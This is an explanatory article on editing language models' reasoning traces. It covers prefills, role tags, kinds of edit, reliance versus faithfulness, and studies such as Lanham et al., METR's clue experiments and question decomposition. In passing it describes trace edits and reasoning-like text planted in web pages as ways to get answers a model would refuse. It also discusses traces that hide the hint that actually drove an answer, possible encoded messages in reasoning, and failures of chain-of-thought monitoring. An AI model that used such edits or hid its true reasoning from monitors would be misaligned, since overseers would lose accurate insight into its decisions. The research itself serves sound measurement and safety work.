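# Editing a model's past reasoning to measure, attack and control it

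## What a reasoning trace is and how it can be edited

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Given a maths problem, it restates the question, attempts a solution, checks it and perhaps changes approach, then writes the answer meant for the user. The working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are two early and well-known reasoning models.

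The trace is ordinary text, and the model's later words depend on it, so anyone who can change the text can change what comes next. Researchers edit the trace to find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Attackers edit it to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, and developers edit it to keep a model on task.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model uses these probabilities to draw the next token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back in. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the text. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can yield two different traces.

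*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) has a notation for this that is handy for talking about edits. Let $x$ be the context, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to write. The $i$-th token of the reasoning is then

$r_i = \mathrm{LM}([x, r_{<i}])$

where $r_{<i}$ stands for all the reasoning tokens before it and the square brackets join sequences end to end. Once the trace $r$ is complete, the $j$-th token of the answer is

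$y_j = \mathrm{LM}([x, r, y_{<j}])$.

In the second formula, $r$ is just a sequence of tokens, and the formula has no term for who wrote it. If someone replaces $r$ with a different sequence $\tilde{r}$, the model computes its answer from $\tilde{r}$ by the same procedure.

The model keeps no private memory of its thinking that survives an edit. The network computes internal values for every token, and the software stores them to save time, but the same text produces the same values (aside from rounding) whether the model or a person wrote it. After an edit, the software recomputes the values from the edited text. Any sign of who wrote the text must therefore be in the text itself, such as a phrase the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

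### Role tags and prefills

The developer's instructions, the user's question and the model's reasoning sit in that one sequence, and tags mark where each begins and ends. DeepSeek's R1 puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a more elaborate format, for two models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download. Every message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool (for things like search results). OpenAI trained the models to favour whichever role comes earlier in that list when instructions conflict. The assistant's messages also have a channel, which is "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for calls to tools and "final" for the answer.

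OpenAI's software for this format comes with a sample conversation, written as a single string. The string contains a system message with the date and the reasoning level, a developer's instruction to respond in riddles, and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. It ends with the marker that opens the assistant's message, and the model continues from there. Whoever controls the string can add text after that marker. Text placed at the start of the model's turn, or of its trace, is called a prefill, and the model must continue from it.

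A tag doesn't prove who wrote the text inside it, and it may not determine how the model treats that text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to tell roles apart from models' internal values. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. On a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers gave the reasoning passages an average score of 85% for being reasoning. The score was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the style of the writing was enough to produce a high score without reasoning tags. This result comes from one conversation, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for other roles and models.

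### Five kinds of edit

Suppose a user asks how much change Ana gets if she buys four pens at 3 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. The model's trace is "Four pens cost 12 euros. 20 minus 12 is 8. The change is 8 euros." and its answer is 8 euros. The example is invented, but researchers use the edits described below.

| Edit | What the experimenter does | The trace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
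| Cut | Removes part of the trace | Four pens cost 12 euros. |
| Corrupt | Makes a detail wrong | Four pens cost 14 euros. |
| Insert | Adds a thought | Four pens cost 12 euros. Ana also has a voucher for 2 euros. |
| Replace | Swaps in another text | The train leaves at 9 and takes two hours, so it arrives at 11. |
| Resample | Keeps the trace up to a chosen point and lets the model write the rest again, usually many times | Four pens cost 12 euros. (Then new text on each run.) |

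The experimenter also has to decide what happens after the edit. One option is to end the reasoning there and ask for the answer. With "14 euros" in the trace, the model may then follow the error and answer 6, or work from the question and answer 8. A second option is to let the model continue reasoning, in which case it may also write that four times three is 12 and correct itself. A third is to corrupt the first sentence and leave the later ones unchanged. The trace then contradicts itself, and an answer of 8 may just come from the later sentences.

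In every case, the experimenter supplies the edited trace as a prefill and the model continues from there. *Thinking Intervention* expresses this as a function that takes the context and the reasoning so far and returns either "no intervention" or a new sequence that replaces that reasoning. A program can therefore edit the trace while the model is still writing it.

How long an edit lasts depends on the model. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to remove the reasoning of past turns from the conversation, so an edited thought can affect later turns only through the answer it led to. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, recent Claude models keep the reasoning of all earlier turns in context by default.

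### On-policy and off-policy edits

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is how it chooses the next step given what came before. An on-policy edit uses only text that the model generated from the same preceding context. An off-policy edit inserts text that the model would probably not have written at that point. For example, a capable model almost never writes that four 3-euro pens cost 14 euros, so inserting that claim is an off-policy edit.

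Resampling is on-policy by construction. It can even supply errors if the experimenter resamples the first sentence until the model gets the total wrong unaided. If the model makes this mistake once in ten thousand tries, that takes about ten thousand tries on average.

A sentence that the same model wrote in reply to another question has the right style, but it is off-policy here because the model wrote it in a different context. Cutting the reasoning short can also introduce off-policy text, even though every remaining word is the model's own. To end the reasoning after "Four pens cost 12 euros", the experimenter has to insert the closing tag where the model would probably have kept going. The model may react to the strangeness of off-policy text more than to its content, which makes it harder to draw conclusions when the answer stays the same.

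### Reliance and faithfulness

Reliance is the degree to which changing the trace changes the answer. It can be measured by comparing the model's answers after $r$ with its answers after $\tilde{r}$. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a toy example of reliance without faithfulness. A model gets a problem it cannot solve, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". After some failed attempts in its trace, the model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The model does the arithmetic in the trace, so changing 16 to 18 would probably change the answer to 25. But the trace is unfaithful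 because it credits a made-up dream for numbers that came from the clue.

Conversely, a trace can be faithful without the model relying on it. A model asked for the capital of France might write "I know this one, it's Paris" in its trace. This is a roughly accurate account of what happened, but the model still answers Paris if the sentence is deleted. If the trace had instead contained a paragraph of deduction from French history, it would have been neither faithful nor relied on. Such a deduction is called post-hoc reasoning because the model writes it after the answer is already settled, so it doesn't affect the answer.

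METR also tested whether traces reveal the reasoning a model needs to reach its answer. It took maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and gave the model a clue to the answer, drawn from a set of 131 that ranged from obvious to intricate. It also measured how well each model could decode each clue without reasoning. If the model almost never could, a correct answer implies that it decoded the clue in its reasoning. METR examined 21,272 such runs by Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Only three had traces that plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the clue. Under a stricter standard, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard.

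So when a model needs the trace to complete a task, the trace tends to show the steps but may lack an accurate account of where they came from. This result is limited because METR needed a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently. METR also read the traces without editing them, so it inferred that the models relied on them from what the models could not do without reasoning.

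### Who can edit a trace

Anyone can edit the reasoning trace of an open-weight model, because the user runs the software, controls the whole string and can put any text after any tag. This doesn't require special hardware. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-20b, whose full trace is visible, can run on 16 gigabytes of memory. The company behind a closed model can edit that model's traces in the same way, and so can any outsider it gives that level of access.

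Ordinary customers of the closed models have lost most of the access they had. In 2025 Anthropic recommended prefills to developers, for example to make Claude use a fixed data format or stay in character during role-play. Prefills worked only when extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the reasoning stage, was switched off. Anthropic now rejects a prefilled final turn on Claude 4.6 and all later models, whether or not the model is reasoning.

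The trace itself is also inaccessible. A developer who calls Claude receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and, at most, a summary written by a different model. The developer returns the encrypted copy with the next message so that Claude can build on its earlier thoughts, and may not edit or rearrange the latest reasoning blocks. With some restrictions, the developer may remove whole blocks from earlier turns, so a crude form of the cut is still possible.

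Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service has also checked that each reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, it returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened from 31 August 2026 on four other models. Anthropic has commercial as well as protective reasons for the check. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside, and rivals could then train their own models on the result, a practice called distillation.

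OpenAI and Google have similar rules. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of its current models, only encrypted items for developers to pass back. Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to return Gemini's encrypted thoughts unchanged, and Gemini 3 models return an error if a required one is missing. If a developer changes an earlier turn, Google omits from the context any thoughts that no longer match.

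An outside researcher who wants to rewrite a trace word by word therefore has to use open-weight models, and the strongest models are closed. Outsiders can still put text that resembles reasoning into a message or a web page, as some attacks do, and the model may treat it as its own reasoning.

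## What an edit can and cannot prove

To test whether a reasoning trace affects a model's answer, an experimenter edits the trace, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the answer changes. The result is hard to interpret because the model still has the question and may get the answer from it.

### Two paths from question to answer

The formula for the answer, $y_j = \mathrm{LM}([x, r, y_{<j}])$, contains both the context $x$, which includes the question, and the trace $r$. The question can therefore affect the answer by two paths:

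- through the trace: $x \to r \to y$
- around the trace: $x \to y$

A model can reach its answer by two paths. The question can shape the reasoning trace, which then shapes the answer, or the model can recall or work out the answer internally without relying on the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the second path a shortcut. A model can use both paths in the same run.

Statisticians separate such paths with mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher would give patients the drug but hold their aspirin at the level they would take without it. To find the effect through aspirin, the researcher would withhold the drug and give patients as much aspirin as they would have taken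 with it. This is hard with people, since nobody can both receive and not receive a treatment, but easy with a language model, which can be run on any question with any trace.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied this method to reasoning traces. They changed a question slightly, for instance by asking whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune instead of Vulcan, then paired each version of the question with the other's trace.

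We can do the same with the question of how much change Ana gets when she buys four pens at 3 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. Let $x$ be this question and $r$ its trace. Let $x'$ be the question with five pens, for which the change is 5 euros, and $r'$ its trace. Let $p(x, r)$ be the probability that the model answers "5 euros" given question $x$ and trace $r$. The numbers are invented.

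| Effect | What changes | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Question and trace | $p(x', r') - p(x, r)$ | 98% − 0% = 98 points |
| Direct | Question only | $p(x', r) - p(x, r)$ | 30% − 0% = 30 points |
| Mediated | Trace only | $p(x, r') - p(x, r)$ | 60% − 0% = 60 points |

Here the direct and mediated effects add up to 90 points, while the total effect is 98. The sums can differ because the two paths can interact. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect, and if aspirin alone doesn't help either, the mediated effect is also zero, even though the treatment works. Similarly, a trace that reads "subtract the cost from 20" is useless without the question, which contains the prices.

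### Full trace, cut trace, no trace

Most editing experiments keep the question fixed and change only the trace, which tests whether the trace affects the answer at all.

A harder problem is to calculate the change from a 50-euro note after buying 17 notebooks at 2.35 euros each. The trace is "Ten notebooks cost 23.50 euros. Seven more cost 16.45. Together that is 39.95. 50 minus 39.95 is 10.05." The experimenter cuts each trace off at the halfway point, then removes it entirely, and each time records how often the model still gives its original answer. These numbers are invented too.

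| What the model gets | Pens: answers 8 | Notebooks: answers 10.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99% | 98% |
| First half of the trace | 99% | 60% |
| No trace | 98% | 15% |

For the notebooks, the trace raises the probability by 83 points, 45 from the first half and 38 from the second. An experimenter who tried only the cut, without the no-trace run, would see the answer survive in 60% of runs and might wrongly think the reasoning mostly unnecessary.

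For the pens, the trace adds one point, so the model can answer without it. But when the trace was there, the model may still have read the answer from it.

### When the answer changes

An edit can change the answer without proving that the model uses its trace, because odd text can disturb a model regardless of what it means. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced traces with rows of dots. On some tasks accuracy fell slightly as the rows grew longer, although dots contain no reasoning that could mislead a model. They suggest this happened because the model had not seen such text in training.

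An edit proves more when the experimenter can predict the new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) uses tasks in which the intermediate text determines the result, such as a grading checklist whose items add up to a score. If the experimenter flips one item, only one new score is correct. A model that gives this score has probably followed the edit, while any other change may just be confusion.

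Even when the answer changes to match the edit, this shows only that the model can follow the trace. In an ordinary run, the trace and the question lead to the same answer, so the model could be taking its answer from the question. After the edit they lead to different answers, and the model may then follow the trace even though it did not depend on the trace before.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to measure how much this matters. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, facts about invented words and asked it questions that required two to six lookups in a row. When they replaced the result of one step in the text, the model gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and used activation patching, which replaced the model's internal values at the words stating the step with values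 from a run where the step had a different result. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. The gap between the two methods was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points for two lookups compared with 7 for six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate reliance. Some of the gap between the text-edit and patching results may instead come from the limits of patching. Patching the original fact in the prompt, which they treat as an upper bound for the method, changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases.

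### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer suggests post-hoc reasoning, but it has several other explanations.

The question may be easy enough for the model to answer by more than one route. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments which remove one cause at a time will systematically miss such causes. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, removing one step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so the step looks decorative even if the model used all the routes.

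Easy questions cannot explain every case in which an edit leaves the answer unchanged. In a test from Leo Gao's *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (2023), GPT-4 solved school maths problems, Gao changed one number in the trace by up to 3, and GPT-4 rewrote the rest. In 68% of the cases where GPT-4 had originally been right, the error did not carry through to the answer. On problems that GPT-4 could solve only with a trace, it still got 65% right after the edit. Gao suggests that the model may treat the wrong number as a typo. It may also compare the places where a number occurs and use the most common value.

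Often the model repairs the damage openly. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers, changed a digit in one step and let the model continue. They classified 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Continuations |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 44 |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging that its reasoning led elsewhere | 8 |
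| Turned the error into part of a detour that led back to the right answer | 6 |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 2 |

A test that checks only the final answer would treat the first three rows alike, though a model that writes "wait" and redoes the sum is plausibly using its trace. Kang and colleagues caution that even this model could already know the total and write the correction only to reach it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that overruling a planted mistake may be the preferred behaviour, even though tests of this type count it as unfaithful.

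A model can also write a deleted step again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often do this with important ideas, so the answer may depend on a thought the experimenter thinks is gone. It also found that sentences inserted from elsewhere often looked out of place and that models ignored them or soon overrode them, though a model that does this may still depend heavily on sentences it wrote itself.

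Finally, the model may try to follow the edit and get the next step wrong. Somov and colleagues tested twelve models and found that most of them often gave a decision that matched their own checklist, but did not reliably update the decision when the checklist changed. Most of this problem disappeared when an external tool calculated the decision from the checklist, so the models may have had trouble with the calculation. But the tool also prevents a model from ignoring the checklist, so this result does not show how much of the problem came from calculation errors and how much from ignoring the checklist.

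### Reliance without faithfulness

Even if good experiments have ruled out all of these alternatives and the model relies on its trace, the trace may still leave out something that influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets three requirements for faithfulness: the trace contains the information needed for the answer, no shortcut bypasses the trace, and changing the trace changes the answer, which is called necessity. The three are logically independent, and editing the trace tests only necessity.

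Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, supplied the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This is a mediated effect, because the hint was no longer in the question and could influence the answer only through the trace.

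Zaman and Srivastava found mediated effects of this kind in three small models on three question sets (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025). They argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Their evidence is weaker because the model they used to detect mentions of the hint in traces caught only 31% of them. METR found that traces almost always show the steps when the model needs them, but *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports exceptions.

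Conversely, a trace can be accurate without affecting the answer, as in the capital of France example. Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might internally multiply 4 by 3 and subtract the result from 20, then write down those same steps.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the two properties also do not always occur together in practice. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when they had a strong prior belief about the question, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak.

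### Controls

A neutral edit at the same position helps separate the effect of an edit's meaning from the effect of the disturbance. Suppose changing 16.45 to 17.45 in the notebooks trace lowers the probability of the original answer from 98% to 50%, while inserting "The shop is open until six" at that point instead lowers it only to 90%. Then about 8 of the 48 points come from the interruption and 40 from the wrong number. This assumes both edits are equally disturbing, so the neutral text should resemble the real edit in length, style and origin. Researchers who add the thought that a scenario is a test, for example, use neutral insertions as a control. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used a similar control for patching. When they patched the same internal values into a random position, the model gave the predicted answer in only about 11% of cases.

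Repeated sampling matters because answers vary even without an edit. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, one run before an edit and one after it will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, even if the edit does nothing. With 100 runs, the standard error of the 60% figure is about 5 points, so a large effect can be detected but not a small one.

On-policy replacements reduce the problem of foreign text. Macar and colleagues have the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen position and keep those with the meaning they want to test. In their experiments, these replacements had larger and more consistent effects than text inserted from elsewhere. The method works only for content that the model sometimes produces at that point, so it is poorly suited to blatant errors.

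### When the edit changes the mechanism

Even a well-controlled edit may change the behavior it is meant to measure. A model might rely on a step in normal runs but stop relying on it once an edit makes the step look wrong. The edit would then show how the model handles damaged reasoning, which may differ from how it usually reasons.

Kang and colleagues found evidence of this in one step of their addition problems. They looked at attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. When the model could adjust its attention freely, it followed a planted number 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to use attention patterns from unedited runs on other problems, it followed the number 73.3% of the time. Patterns from edited runs gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention in place does not by itself explain the rise. The model apparently shifted its attention in response to the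 planted number.

This result has a similar problem, because fixing the attention is also an intervention. It may force the model to read a number it would not normally need. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a normally unimportant internal value activated a dormant pathway and changed the output.

Here the text edit appears to understate reliance, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that it overstates reliance. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that can add will easily spot a wrong sum, but it has less reason to notice when one invented word replaces another. If so, no single correction will work for all text edits, and researchers have to check the size and direction of the bias for each task and model.

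## The first tests, which cut, corrupted or blanked out the reasoning

In 2023, before the first reasoning models came out, Lanham and colleagues devised four ways of editing a trace that later researchers have reused and argued over. Their model was an ordinary chat assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). It wrote out its steps only because they started its reply with "Let's think step by step". They gave it questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. After each trace, they asked for the single most likely answer and measured the probability the model gave each option.

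On seven of the eight tests, the model got more questions right with a trace than without one. Even so, a trace that comes with a better answer may misrepresent how the model got there. Lanham and colleagues tested for three ways this could happen:

- The trace is post-hoc. They tested this by cutting the trace short and by planting mistakes in it.
- The model uses the extra tokens for calculations that it never writes down. They tested this by replacing the trace with dots.
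- The wording carries information that human readers can't see. They tested this by paraphrasing the trace.

### Cutting the trace short

In the first test, known as early answering, they gave the model none of each trace, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, asking for the answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of four, the other three probably didn't affect that answer.

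They summarised the results in a score called the area over the curve. Let $m(f)$ be the share of answers that match the full-trace answer when the model gets a fraction $f$ of the trace. The score is the area between this curve and the 100% line:

$\mathrm{AOC} = \int_0^1 (1 - m(f))\,df$

Suppose that for four-sentence traces the answers match 40% of the time with no sentences, then 50%, 60%, 80% and finally 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.35 above the lines. A task's overall score averages the areas for different trace lengths, weighted by how common each length is. A score of 0 means no cut changed any answer, and a higher score means the model needed more of the trace.

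| Task | Questions | Right without trace | Right with trace | AOC, cuts | AOC, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from China's civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
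| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, and most of the change came in its last two sentences. It changed fewer than 10% of the answers on the three science tasks at the bottom of the table.

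Much of this range probably reflects how well the model did without a trace. It got 96% of ARC Easy right, so a trace could add almost nothing. On AQuA, it got 28% right, when random guessing among the five options would get 20%. An answer that is close to a guess will rarely match the answer after a full trace.

The score had little relation to how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score, but the trace raised accuracy by only one point. This can happen because accuracy is a net figure. If a trace turns ten wrong answers into right ones and nine right answers into wrong ones, 19 answers have changed but the number of right answers has risen by only one. On HellaSwag, the trace lowered accuracy and still changed a fair number of answers, so a model can evidently rely on reasoning that doesn't improve its accuracy.

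### Planting a mistake

In the second test, a model trained only to predict text rewrote one sentence of the trace to introduce an error. Lanham and colleagues replaced the original sentence with this one, deleted everything after it, and let the assistant continue.

In one of their examples, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its original trace, it multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%, which was option D. The researchers then changed the 24% in the trace to 20%. The model continued from there, calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, found that 6% was not among the options, and chose option C, 4.67%.

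Lanham and colleagues cite this example when they write that the model often picks the closest option in such cases. But 7.2% is closer to 6% than 4.67% is (1.2 points away compared with 1.33), so if the model had picked the closest option, it would have answered D, as before. The test would then have counted the mistake as having no effect, even though the model had based its whole calculation on it. So a test with a fixed list of options can miss some of the model's reliance on its reasoning.

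The mistakes test ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as the cuts, and its scores were higher on every task. Higher scores make sense because a mistake can push the model towards a particular wrong answer, which a cut doesn't do. Some of the difference may also be noise, because the model rewrote everything after the planted sentence and its answers vary between runs. But Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the planted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may have contained none, which would lower the scores.

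Traces of four sentences also give a model little opportunity to notice an error, whereas reasoning models with long traces often recover from one.

### Dots and paraphrases

A row of dots lets the model do more computation, because later tokens can use the internal values computed at earlier ones. A model could in principle work on a problem while it processes the dots. It could do the same while it processes the words of a trace, in which case the benefit would come from the extra computation rather than from what the words say.

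Lanham and colleagues varied the length of the rows in steps of five tokens, from zero up to the longest of the 100 traces for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, so for this model the extra tokens alone didn't explain why traces helped.

The paraphrase test looked for hidden messages in the wording of the reasoning. Rewording should destroy any such message. A model could learn to write such messages during training, because human feedback may reward correct answers while penalising length, which could favour a compressed private code. The feedback may also discourage certain kinds of reasoning, which could teach the model to disguise them.

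Lanham and colleagues had another language model reword the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on, and the assistant continued from the reworded text. The paraphrasing model couldn't see the question, so it couldn't solve the problem and add the answer to the text. They didn't paraphrase whole traces, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every task, so the traces' usefulness probably didn't depend on their exact wording.

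This result also helps interpret the mistakes test. Both edits insert text written by another model and let the assistant continue, but a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Since paraphrases barely affected accuracy, the other model's wording is unlikely to explain most of the effect of the mistakes.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of how the model reached its answers, which limits all four tests. They also suggest that their results may not hold for models trained without human feedback. Such models learn only to continue text plausibly, so they may follow their own earlier words more closely.

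### Larger models changed their answers less

If models ignore a trace because they can answer without it, stronger models should ignore it more often. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a family of models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing power, they made only the most drastic cut, removing the whole trace, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other model in the family on six. The smaller models, whose accuracy hardly improved with a trace, changed their answers less often, perhaps because they couldn't yet make good use of one.

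Lanham and colleagues then repeated the comparison with addition, where they could control the difficulty. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits and wrote the total instead of choosing it from a list. Larger models more often gave the same total with and without a trace, and models of any size did so more often when the sums were easier. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to use a weaker model than the best available.

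Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, challenged this reading. They ran the same comparison on three families of openly available models, Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia DPO, and found that it can misjudge weak models. A model that can't do a task often favours one answer letter. If it answers A to almost every question, its answers are mostly the same with or without a trace, and the measure counts this as ignoring the trace.

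To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without a trace, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided the original measure by this number:

$\text{normalised score} = \dfrac{\text{share of same answers with and without a trace}}{\text{share of same letters after a shuffle}}$

Suppose a weak model says A 90% of the time regardless of the question, and that both shares are therefore about 90%. Its normalised score is 1. A strong model that knows the answers may also match itself 90% of the time with and without a trace. But with four options, a shuffle leaves the right answer at the same letter only about 25% of the time, so this model's score is 90/25, or 3.6. (These numbers are invented.)

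The correction made a large difference for the weakest models, which had seemed to disregard the trace mostly because they preferred certain letters. In Llama 2, however, larger models relied less on the trace with or without the correction. Reliance also didn't start to fall at 13 billion parameters in every family. It peaked at about 1 billion in Pythia, and in Llama 2 it seemed to fall from the smallest model, which has 7 billion, onwards.

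Bentham and colleagues also found that the normalised score closely follows accuracy, which accounts for 74% of the variation in the score ($R^2 = 0.74$). They argue that this makes the score a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because it would imply that a model reasons less faithfully whenever it is good at a task.

This argument is weaker than the $R^2$ of 0.74 suggests, because some of that correlation probably comes from the correction formula. Before the correction, $R^2$ was only 0.025. The formula divides by how often a model picks the same letter after the answer options are reordered. A model that knows the answers rarely does this, so accurate models get higher normalised scores almost by construction.

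Their broader doubt about the measure still holds, because a model that can answer without a trace may still use the trace when it has one, as with Ana's pens.

A later comparison with human judgement also found accuracy hard to separate from faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested how well automatic measures could tell apart traces that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Each measure was scored by how often it ranked a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, so chance is 50%. Treating a wrong answer as the sign of unfaithfulness scored 69.6%, at least as good as every purpose-built metric. Only a language model prompted to judge the traces did better, at 78.2%.

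In this study, unfaithfulness was associated with wrong answers, which 69% of the unfaithful traces gave. Under the normalised score of Bentham and colleagues, unfaithfulness was associated with high accuracy. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because this study compares traces and Bentham and colleagues compare models, but they suggest that the human judgements and the formula measured different things.

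### Splitting the question into parts

Choosing a weaker model increases reliance on the trace but sacrifices capability. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead kept the same model and changed the form of its reasoning. They gave 1,200 questions from four tests to an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

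One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In their main method, the model first splits this question into smaller ones, such as when each band formed. It then answers each one in a fresh context that leaves out the original question, and gets 1996 and 2004. Finally, it receives the original question with these answers and outputs "yes". They also tried a milder version, in which the model writes the smaller questions and their answers in one continuous trace.

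| | Ordinary trace | Parts in one context | Parts in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Area over the curve for cuts, out of 100 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts more than tripled the effect of a planted mistake but lowered accuracy by about four points. The model got 79.7% right with worked examples and no reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from an ordinary trace.

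The last row of the table measures the influence of a user's remark that a certain wrong answer was probably correct. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw a trace mention the remark. Answering the smaller questions in separate contexts reduced the damage because the model couldn't see the remark while it answered them. When the questions shared one context, the model relied more on its trace and became three times as sensitive to planted mistakes, but it also became more vulnerable to the unmentioned remark.

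The choice of questions may have made the mistakes more likely to show up in the answers. Two of the four tests had only yes-or-no answers, and changing 1996 to 2010 in the example is enough to turn a yes into a no. Other researchers have since tried to train models to give answers that are more sensitive to such mistakes.

### What models can now do without a trace

The finding that dots don't help also held for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023). But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that such filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks, and warned that the failures of existing models were weak evidence about larger ones.

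By the end of 2025, the finding no longer held for several leading models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer maths problems immediately with just a number. Some prompts contained only the problem, some added a row of numbers counting upwards, and some repeated the problem several times. These are the results for arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers:

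| Model | Problem only | Counting to 100 | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

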